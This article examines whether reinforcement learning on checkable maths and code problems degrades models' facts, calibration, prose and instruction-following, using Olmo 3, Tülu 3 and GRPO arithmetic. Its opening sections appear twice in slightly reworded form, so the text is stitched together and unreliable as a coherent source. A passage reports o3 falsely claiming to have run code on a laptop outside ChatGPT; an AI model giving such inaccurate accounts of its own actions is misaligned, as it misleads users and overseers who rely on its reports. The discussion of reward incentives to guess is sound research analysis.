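# Does training on maths and code make language models worse at what cannot be checked?

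## How models are trained on problems with checkable answers

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a piece of a word), and it writes by drawing one token after another. Since late 2024, developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models, which write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before answering. Developers produce this behaviour largely by giving the model maths and programming problems, checking its answers with another program, and adjusting the model to make correct answers more likely.

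Scores in maths and code have risen steeply under this training. Over the same period, developers, researchers and users have reported losses in factual accuracy, honesty about confidence, readable language, good prose and instruction-following, which programs check only in part or not at all. Whether the training causes these losses is disputed, and the answer depends on details of the method, especially what the score includes and leaves out.

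### From raw text to a reasoning model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and an intermediate copy of the model (a checkpoint) for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The first stage produces a base model. It is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other documents, and is scored only on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. A base model may well continue a question with more questions, since documents do that too. But the Olmo 3 base model has also been trained on some instructions and reasoning traces, which the developers deliberately include in the 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that follow the main run.

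The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written example answers token by token. It learns to match each example's tone, layout and mistakes as well as its conclusion. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples, all generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training a model to imitate another model's output is called distillation.

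Preference training works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer and then scores answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no scoring model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that DPO's loss falls as the model widens the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected answer, relative to a frozen copy of itself. Preference training reinforces whatever made the judge prefer an answer, which can include clarity or tact. The preference need not come from a person. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of its size, so training favoured answers more like the large model's than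 the small one's.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. It kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the learned preference model with a verifier, a function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. Olmo 3's maths verifier tidies the final answer, compares it with the known result using algebra software and returns 1 or 0. Its code verifier runs tests, and its instruction verifier returns 1 only if the answer meets every constraint in the prompt, such as a word limit.

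Training on problems with checkable answers can also include prompts without them. About a fifth of the 104,869 prompts in this stage of Olmo 3 Think's training are general chat, for which another language model scores the responses between 0 and 1.

Most developers run the imitation stage before reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces this order to the makers of DeepSeek-R1, who found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced messy output. Applying RLVR directly to a base model, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is usually called pure reinforcement learning.

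### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

A bare score of 1 or 0 does not say how hard to push. A right answer to a question the model always solves carries no news, while a right answer to one it nearly always fails carries a lot. Earlier methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a comparison inside a group, under the name group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The program samples several answers to the same question, scores each, and computes for each one

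advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If a model gives eight answers to one problem and two are right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. (*Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) also divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation; software that divides by one less gets 0.463 and scores slightly closer to zero.) Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers in proportion to 1.73 and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong answers in proportion to 0.58. A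 limit called the clip keeps a single update from going too far.

If only one of the eight answers were right, it would get +2.65 and the others −0.38, so rare successes have the largest effect on training. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that the learning comes from the spread of scores within the group, however many answers were wrong. Ettinger and colleagues discard groups whose scores are all the same. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation, arguing that it inflates the weight of questions that are far too easy or far too hard. In their version, the two right answers get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25.

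### What the score leaves out

Suppose that one of the two right answers is a clean derivation, while the other misstates a theorem, makes a second mistake that cancels the first, switches to Chinese halfway through and ends on the correct number. Every token in both answers gets +1.73, including the false theorem. Among the six wrong answers, one may be stated as certain and another as a guess, and both get −0.58. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that because the reward depends only on correctness, a confident mistake is penalised no more than a hesitant one. The standard verifier checks only the final answer, but *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a trained model scores each step of the working.

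Training can still change these unscored properties, and nothing in the score reverses the change. In the earlier group of eight, suppose that switching language is unrelated to being right, so that one of the two right answers does it and three of the six wrong ones do. The pushes on the habit add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero. But groups are small, so chance can make them uneven. If both right answers and the same three wrong ones switch language, the sum is +1.73 and the habit grows a little. Over many groups, these accidents should roughly cancel if the property really is unrelated to correctness, and the property drifts without direction. If it has even a slight connection with correctness, it moves steadily one way.

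When the score penalises a property, it determines which way training changes that property. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has examples of both penalised and unpenalised properties.

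## How models are trained on problems with checkable answers

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one according to those probabilities. Since late 2024, developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models, which write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers produce this behaviour largely by giving the model mathematics and programming problems, checking its answers with another program, and adjusting the model to make correct answers more likely.

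Scores in maths and code have risen steeply under this training. Over the same period, developers, researchers and users have reported that models have become worse at things programs check only partly or not at all: getting facts right, being honest about confidence, writing readably and well, and following instructions. People disagree about whether the training causes these losses, and the disagreement centres on details of the method, especially what the score includes.

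### From raw text to a reasoning model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and an intermediate copy of the model (a checkpoint) for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The first stage produces a base model by training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other documents. The model is scored only on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A base model may well continue a question with more questions, since documents do that too. The term "base model" is imprecise, though, because the developers follow the main run with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that deliberately include instructions and reasoning traces.

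The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written example answers token by token. It learns to match each example's tone, layout and mistakes as well as its conclusion. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, contains about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training a model to imitate another model's output is called distillation.

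Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer and then scores answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, its loss falls as the model widens the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected answer, relative to a frozen reference copy. Training reinforces whatever made the judge prefer an answer, which can include clarity or tact. Pairs can also be made without a judge. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of its size, so the preference was for answers more like the large model's than the small one's.

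The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*. They kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the learned preference model with a verifier, a function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The model writes its own answers rather than copying examples, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Olmo 3's maths verifier cleans up the final answer, compares it with the known result using algebra software, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Its code verifier runs tests, and its instruction verifier returns 1 only if the answer meets every constraint in the prompt, such as a word limit.

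In practice, the label is used a little loosely. About a fifth of the 104,869 prompts in this stage of Olmo 3 Think's training are general chat, and for those another language model scores the responses from 0 to 1.

Most developers train a model by imitation before they use reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to the makers of DeepSeek-R1, who found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced messy output. Pure reinforcement learning skips the imitation stage and applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) directly to a base model, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

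### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

A bare score of 1 or 0 does not settle how hard to push. A right answer to a question the model always solves carries no news, while a right answer to one it nearly always fails carries a lot. Earlier methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a comparison inside a group, under the name group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The program samples several answers to the same question, scores each, and computes for each one

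advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If a model gives eight answers to one problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25. The right answers lie 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is 0.1875 and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing each answer's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. (This standard deviation divides by the group size, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does; software that divides by one less gets 0.463 and scores slightly closer to zero.) Every token gets the score of the answer it belongs to, so tokens in right answers become more likely and tokens in wrong answers less likely. A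 limit on the size of each step, called the clip, keeps a single update from going too far.

If only one of the eight answers were right, it would get +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a right answer has more influence when it is rare. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that the model therefore learns only from differences in score within a group, and learns nothing when all the answers are wrong. Ettinger and colleagues discard groups whose answers all get the same score. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation because, they argue, it gives too much weight to questions that are far too easy or far too hard. With two right answers and six wrong, their version gives the right ones +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

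### What the score leaves out

Suppose that one of the two right answers is a clean derivation, while the other misstates a theorem, makes a second error that cancels the first, switches to Chinese halfway through and ends on the correct number. Both get +1.73. Among the six wrong answers, one may present its result as certain and another may present it as a guess, and both get −0.58. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that the reward depends on correctness alone, so a confident mistake is penalised no more than a hesitant one. A standard maths verifier checks only the final answer, but *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a trained model scores each step of the working.

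Training can still change the properties that the score ignores, and nothing in the score reverses those changes. In the earlier group of eight, suppose that switching language is unrelated to correctness, so that one of the two right answers and three of the six wrong ones do it. The pushes on the habit add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is about zero. But groups are small, so the split can be uneven by chance. If both right answers switch language, along with the same three wrong ones, the sum is about +1.73 and the habit grows a little. Over many groups, these chance effects should roughly cancel, and the property drifts without a consistent direction. If the property is even slightly correlated with correctness, it moves steadily in one direction.

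A score that penalises a property directly trains the model to avoid it. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deducts points for length. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens loses nothing, and the deduction then grows steadily to a full point at 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point whether or not it is correct, so training discourages very long answers.

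The same developers also found that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. They had started with the original GRPO, which averages over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, training penalised the gibberish too weakly to suppress it. Answers grew longer and more random until the developers changed the weighting.

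It is not always obvious whether the reward depends on a particular property of an answer. Stating 90% confidence makes no difference to the reward. But "I don't know" doesn't match the known result, so it scores 0 like any mistake, and training makes it less likely when at least one answer in the group is right.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

One term in the original objective applies to all the unscored properties at once. It penalises the trained model for moving away from a frozen reference model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference. If the reference model picks two phrasings equally often and the trained model picks them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence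 is about 0.37; if nothing has changed, it is zero. The objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

The KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, in style and language as much as in anything else. But the reference is usually the model after SFT, so the penalty also preserves any faults SFT introduced. And because the penalty is computed on the training prompts, which are mostly maths and code problems, it only indirectly protects how the model writes something like a letter.

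Some recipes drop the restriction on how far the model can move from where it started. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. Ettinger and colleagues add that leaving it out allows freer updates and, in their experience, doesn't lead to instability or to over-optimisation, where the score rises but the model gets worse. Earlier, however, Lambert and colleagues found that as they weakened the restriction by lowering β on school maths problems, the model moved further and its average over the whole set of tests usually fell, though in one set of runs the model that moved furthest had the best average.

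Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty, because it strengthens answers the model already writes. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues this, and reports that the amount a model forgets follows its KL distance from the starting point. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between the two, which would leave nearly three quarters of the variation in forgetting unexplained. The argument is also in tension with *DAPO*'s premise that long-reasoning models move far from their starting point, and *RL's Razor* leaves open whether its result holds for the largest models. Practice remains divided, and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) still includes the penalty in its objective.

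### What counts as a regression

Reports of regressions, or lost abilities, compare a model with itself before a training stage, with the developer's previous release, or with itself when reasoning is switched off. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of a single stage. Lambert and colleagues make this comparison for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, whose RLVR stage used maths problems and instructions with checkable constraints.

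| Test | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths, trained on) | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition maths, trained on) | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions, trained on) | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, marked by a model) | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.2 | 85.5 |

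Scores rose on the trained skills and also on chat, which no verifier scored. Knowledge scores fell by about a point or less, which may well be noise. Most of the fall in safety came from one test, which uses prompts designed to trick the model into harmful replies. The score on that test fell from 69.7 to 62.0. These figures are for a checkpoint the developers picked for its results on MATH and IFEval. Other runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse elsewhere, so the size of the loss depends partly on when the developers choose to stop training.

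Comparisons between releases are much harder to interpret. On PopQA, a test of facts about obscure people and things, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 Instruct scores 37.2 and the later Olmo 3.1 Think 30.9, while the MATH score rises from 49.2 to 96.2. These scores don't establish that maths training displaced the facts, because the pretraining data, midtraining, imitation examples and preference pairs all changed between the two models, and the older one had also been trained with RLVR on maths.

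Comparing two models released side by side doesn't isolate the effect of one training stage either. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how Olmo 3 Think and its chat counterpart, Olmo 3 Instruct, share one imitation stage on reasoning traces. Instruct then goes through a further imitation stage, gets different preference pairs, and uses a larger set of prompts in its RLVR stage. Any difference between the finished models could come from any of these changes. For this reason, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how models choose between gambles, examined the Olmo checkpoints and found that the gap between reasoning and chat versions may come mainly from the first imitation stage.

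Another comparison runs the same model with its reasoning on and off. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* switches the reasoning off by giving the model an empty reasoning block, so that it goes straight to the answer. The parameters stay the same, so any difference between the two modes comes from writing out the reasoning trace. If training changed the parameters in a way that affects both modes, this comparison does not show it.

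Few developers publish enough to compare a model before and after this training. Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of November 2024, no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Most evidence about commercial models therefore comes from comparing finished products.

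## Three views of why the losses occur

People who accept that models have got worse at writing, or at admitting ignorance, disagree about the cause. Some hold that rewarding correct maths and code directly causes the decline. Others think developers could have kept the lost abilities but put their effort elsewhere. Researchers who compare training stages often suspect another stage, such as imitation training, and a few doubt that anyone has properly measured the loss. These people are often discussing different abilities, so more than one of them may be right.

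### The reward as the cause

Jared Friedman gives the bluntest version of the built-in view in the winter 2027 edition of *Requests for Startups*, a list of companies that the startup investor Y Combinator would like to see founded. He asks for language models that write well. He says that models have become worse at writing as they have become better at code and maths, and that current ones sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He calls this "a structural issue" rather than a temporary glitch, because the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style". The list is undated, but Fogarty (2026) quoted the request in full in *Is AI getting worse at writing?* on 16 November.

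Friedman gives no evidence and doesn't say how the flattening happens, but the drift of unscored habits under RLVR suggests a mechanism. If answers in a stock layout pass the tests slightly more often than rambling answers, training will make that layout more common. The layout could then carry over to prose, since the same parameters produce both code and prose. That step is doubtful, because the reward would make the model's letters or short stories worse only if the model learned the layout as a general habit, not just for programming problems.

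TechSpot reports a similar hypothesis about facts from Neil Chowdhury, a former OpenAI employee who works at the nonprofit AI lab Transluce. He suggests that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o-series reasoning models may amplify problems that earlier post-training had reduced but not removed. If so, a reward could make an existing fault worse simply by not penalising it. Transluce found that o3, one of these models, claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT", which it could not do. A reward for the final answer doesn't penalise such a claim, so the example fits the hypothesis. But it comes from a finished model, so it can't show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

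*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) is closer to a direct test. It reports more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning traces, though it also does not establish which training stage is responsible. As a remedy, it proposes reinforcement learning with a reward that takes factuality into account, which suggests that the problem is what the reward covers.

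So "built in" can be read in two ways. It could mean that training hard on code flattens prose whatever else the developer rewards, or, more weakly, that it does so only if the developer rewards nothing else. Friedman seems to need something nearer the weaker reading, or at least a harm that a developer can avoid by giving up some coding ability. He is asking founders to build a model that people like talking to, and presumably he thinks they can.

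### Who would pay for the repair

Friedman also makes a claim about money, which is that major labs will always put coding and agentic workflows (tasks that a model carries out over many steps, usually with tools) ahead of style if they have to choose. This could be true even if code rewards did no harm to prose, and the rewards could also do harm that the labs would pay to undo. A training experiment can test whether the rewards do harm, but testing the claim about money requires watching what developers do once they know how to fix the problem.

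The same list has a small example of investors wanting models for work that a program can score. Diana Hu asks there for specialised models for manufacturing, energy and biology, and says that the hard part is getting good verifiable rewards.

Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*, makes the fullest case about incentives in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. He too calls poor writing a "structural limitation", but he means something different from Friedman. He lists five causes, and rewards for maths and code are not among them:

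- Style competes with helpfulness, honesty and other aims during preference training, and it is harder to measure than they are.
- Developers train for the average user, which removes quirks.
- Good writing takes longer to read, and people who earn a fixed sum for each piece of training data have little reason to linger over it.
- Training picks up easier signals, such as flattery and length.
- Developers train models to stay neutral on sensitive topics and to avoid strong opinions, whereas the best writing has a clear opinion.

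Lambert also thinks that no developer is willing to give up any maths or coding ability for slightly better prose, and that there is little money in writing anyway. His example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. He says that it wrote slightly better prose than other models and that OpenAI withdrew it almost at once because it was slow and uneconomic. This isn't very strong evidence, because GPT-4.5 was expensive due to its size, and a cheaper model trained to write well might still be profitable.

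His remarks about demand are more persuasive. He expects that as agents spread, no human will read most of the text models produce, and he admits that literary prose would be worse for most of his own uses. He still thinks the problem could be solved with an entirely new post-training process. The journalist Max Read agrees in *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* (Read Max) and adds that nobody has really tried to build a great writer, so the current models are little evidence of what is possible. He compares their tone to that of the short, smooth blurbs at the front of magazines, which overworked staff wrote quickly and most readers found good enough.

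These arguments explain why models write worse than they could, but not why they would write worse than they did in 2024, when the market for fine prose was also small. If their writing has declined since then, either the incentives must have shifted further towards code or something in the training must be harming it.

### Developers' choices

The best-known statement of the choices view came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a meeting with developers on 26 January 2026. Asked about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and he thought it had good reason to. But the company had "limited bandwidth",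 he said, and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later models in the GPT-5 series would write much better than GPT-4.5.

Altman said that OpenAI chose where to put its effort and that the writing came out badly. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a trade that the company made knowingly, but his words don't quite support that, since they are compatible with nobody having expected the writing to come out badly. He also doesn't seem to regard the conflict as permanent. IT Brief Australia reports him saying at the same event that intelligence should be "fungible" across reasoning, communication and software, so that a model good at one can be good at the others. This would be hard to achieve if code rewards flattened prose in the way Friedman describes.

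Neglect can make a skill decline because developers often don't build a new release by adding to the old model. They may change the data at nearly every stage, as with Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. A skill that depended on careful examples in one release can disappear from the next unless someone does that work again. On this account, GPT-5.2's prose got worse because OpenAI didn't repeat whatever had made GPT-4.5's prose good, not because a reward pushed it down.

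Altman's remarks are also compatible with a more harmful reward. Suppose training on code does damage prose, and developers normally repair the damage with a later round of preference training. If a team short of time skipped the repair, Altman could truthfully speak of neglect, and Friedman could truthfully say that the reward flattened the prose. Altman compared two finished products, so we can't tell from his comparison whether the team neglected to improve the prose or neglected to repair damage done by the reward.

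Both men have an interest in the answer they give. Altman sells the next model, so a mistake that his company can correct suits him better than a flaw in the method. Friedman is looking for startups to fund, and a startup has a better chance if the large companies can't or won't fix the problem. Neither statement should carry much weight without experimental evidence, though these interests are no reason to dismiss either man.

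OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* applies a more developed version of the choices view to factual errors. It argues that the most widely used tests reward lucky guesses, so models learn to guess. Its "straightforward fix" is to penalise confident errors more than uncertainty and give partial credit for saying "I'm not sure" when that is appropriate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an admission of ignorance scores 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model does better by declining to answer. If there were no penalty for wrong answers, the same guess would have an expected score of +0.3, which is better than the 0 for declining.

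Friedman might well call that problem built in, since it follows directly from the score. So some of the disagreement is about what counts as RLVR. The pressure to guess is part of the method if RLVR means giving 1 for a match with the known answer and 0 for everything else. But if it means reinforcement learning on whatever a program can score, developers can remove that pressure by changing the scoring. Prose has no similarly simple fix, because no program reliably measures the quality of a writer's voice.

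### A different stage, or no proven loss

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, attribute the losses to imitating reasoning traces and call on developers to rethink their reliance on distilled data. Their argument is somewhat plausible intuitively, since a model that imitates another's reasoning also picks up its tone and layout. Users see a model only after all its training stages, so they could easily blame the reward for losses that an earlier stage caused.

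Preference training may also make models' prose worse. *Generative AI mode collapse* attributes a severe loss of variety and creativity to it, and also mentions instruction tuning, which trains models to imitate answers to instructions. Its examples include the familiar sameness of chatbot prose and models that refuse to write poetry without rhymes. Lambert likewise says that post-training adds nearly all of the chatty style he dislikes, and that base models can write better, though not reliably. OpenAI was using RLHF to train ChatGPT about two years before RLVR had a name, so rewards for maths and code can't have caused all of these problems.

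But preference training doesn't easily explain the recent decline, because Friedman is comparing today's models with those of 2024 and 2025, which had already been through it. Developers may since have used more of it, or taken the preferred answers from other models instead of people, but anyone who blames preference training has to show that something like this happened. Imitation of reasoning traces fits the timing better, because developers adopted it along with reasoning models.

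Some researchers object to the measurements themselves. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use "RLVR tax" for side effects that include overconfidence, fewer admissions of ignorance and weaker instruction-following. They take these effects seriously, but call them "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR", because similar effects follow RLHF and training models to imitate reasoning. They want developers to reward grounding (whether sources support the answer) and well-judged refusals as well as correctness.

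They worry that a model can look better or worse just because it attempts more questions. Suppose that, before training, a model answers 50 questions on a 100-question test, gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and declines the rest. After training, it answers all 100 and gets 48 right and 52 wrong. It looks better if we count right answers, since its accuracy over the whole test has risen from 40% to 48%, but much worse if we count wrong ones, which have risen from 10 to 52. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, its score falls from 30 to −4. Yet the model may know exactly what it knew before and have simply guessed eight more answers correctly.

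Tu and colleagues also argue that many reported gains in reasoning are too large, because researchers gave the trained model more attempts than the untrained one or tested it on problems that had leaked into its training data. If so, the supposed trade-off gave models a smaller gain in reasoning in return for any losses in other abilities. Losses in writing are also hard to measure, since researchers often use another language model to judge it. Tu and colleagues warn that changing the order of the options or the random seed can move such a judge's scores by as much as the gains that papers report. A small drop in judged quality could therefore come from the judge rather than from worse writing.

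Observers disagree even about whether models' creative writing has got better or worse. In the week after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called it "clearly superior" to the company's earlier models at both creative writing and coding. This is one columnist's early impression, and it does not cover GPT-5.2. If it is right, coding and creative writing improved together in at least one release, so one does not always improve at the expense of the other.

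In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found no study among 58 sources in which a specified change both improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under matched conditions. They add that this does not rule out harm.

### What each view predicts

Each explanation implies a prediction about what should happen when developers change only one part of the training. People who say only that the loss is unproven make no prediction of their own, but they are asking for these experiments.

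| Question | The reward does the harm | Developers neglected the ability | Another stage does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss appear when only the reward-driven stage changes? | Yes | Not if the effort spent on the ability stays the same | No; it appears after imitation or preference training |
| Does it grow with more training of this kind? | Yes | Only if the extra training displaces other work | No; it grows with more of the harmful stage |
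| Does it vanish when developers add other rewards? | Partly, or only while those rewards are strong | Yes, if they cover the neglected ability | Perhaps, but changing the harmful stage should work better |
| Does the repair cost reasoning ability? | Yes, on the strong reading | No, only time and money | No, unless the harmful stage also taught the reasoning |

The cleanest test is to compare one model before and after RLVR, as with Tülu 3, but with a proper measure of prose quality. If the prose got worse, that would be evidence that RLVR does harm, but imitation could still be part of the cause. The model might pick up a stilted style from the reasoning traces it imitates, and RLVR might then make that style more common because it tends to accompany correct answers. In that case, the damage would require both stages. Researchers could check by running the same RLVR on two starting models,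 one that had imitated reasoning traces and one that hadn't.

If the reward causes the loss, more training should make the loss larger, but not indefinitely. Problems that the model always solves no longer change it, so the pressure on style should fade as a fixed set of problems becomes easy. If the loss kept growing after that, it would need another explanation. Longer training also often produces longer answers, and readers who dislike the length may report a decline in style, so a fair test has to compare answers of similar length.

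Adding a reward for the lost ability is a better test of remedies than of causes, because a reward for good prose might repair damage done by either imitation or a code reward. A failed repair is more informative. If developers add a sensible reward for style and prose still gets worse as the code training continues, neglect can't be the only cause. If prose recovers completely, that is evidence against the strong reading of the built-in view, though the weaker reading could still be true.

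Whether restoring good prose lowers a model's maths and coding scores matters most for Friedman's claim about money. If the scores fall, Lambert would expect the large companies to reject the change, and they might be acting sensibly given what their customers pay for. If the scores stay the same, the companies have much less of an excuse for leaving the prose as it is, though they would still have to pay for the data and staff. Altman has in effect offered a test by saying he hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. In a complaint made no later than mid-November 2026, Friedman said that the current models still sounded robotic.

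## Maths training by reward and by imitation compared

The best evidence that imitation does more harm than reward comes from Huan and colleagues, who trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems with known answers. They trained one copy by RLVR, using GRPO and rewarding only the correct answer. They trained another by SFT on reasoning traces from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only traces that ended in the right answer. They trained a third to imitate solutions that the larger model wrote with its reasoning switched off.

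They then tested the copies on maths, on other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams) and on four tests they call non-reasoning. These four are CoQA (answering conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (following instructions such as word limits) and HaluEval (telling facts from hallucinations).

| Test | Base | RL | SFT on traces | SFT on plain solutions |
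|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning, average of four | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Non-reasoning, average of four | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

These averages come from the individual scores. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores (57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2) average 51.0, so RL's lead over SFT on traces is about 6 points, not 15. Most of that lead comes from programming, and SFT on traces did slightly better at planning.

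The results are much further apart on non-reasoning tasks, where the RL model gained 7.5 points and the model trained by SFT on traces lost more than half of the base model's score. Greater success at maths can't explain the loss, because the SFT model improved slightly less at maths than the RL model. Huan and colleagues also compared RL and SFT on a broader set of 232,000 questions, again starting from Qwen3-14B-Base. The RL model scored 72.0 on IFEval and the SFT model 31.7.

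### The audit of released models

Huan and colleagues had first seen this pattern in an audit of over 20 openly released models. To compare models that began at different levels, they defined a transferability index. For each test, they calculate

relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before.

They average these gains within a group of tests and compare the result with the average for maths:

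index = 100 × average relative gain in the group / average relative gain in maths.

An index above zero means that group of tests improved along with maths. For the RL copy in the experiment, scores rose by an average of 51.6% on the non-reasoning tests and 175.9% on the maths tests, which gives an index of 29.3. In the audit, the published non-reasoning index is negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models.

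The index is easy to misread because a test with a low starting score can dominate it. The RL copy's CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, which accounts for 88% of that copy's non-reasoning gain, while IFEval accounts for less than 1%. Dividing by the maths gain also distorts comparisons. SFT on plain solutions has an index of −250 and SFT on traces has one of −41, although training on traces did more damage. The plain solutions taught the model little maths, so the formula divides the loss by a much smaller number.

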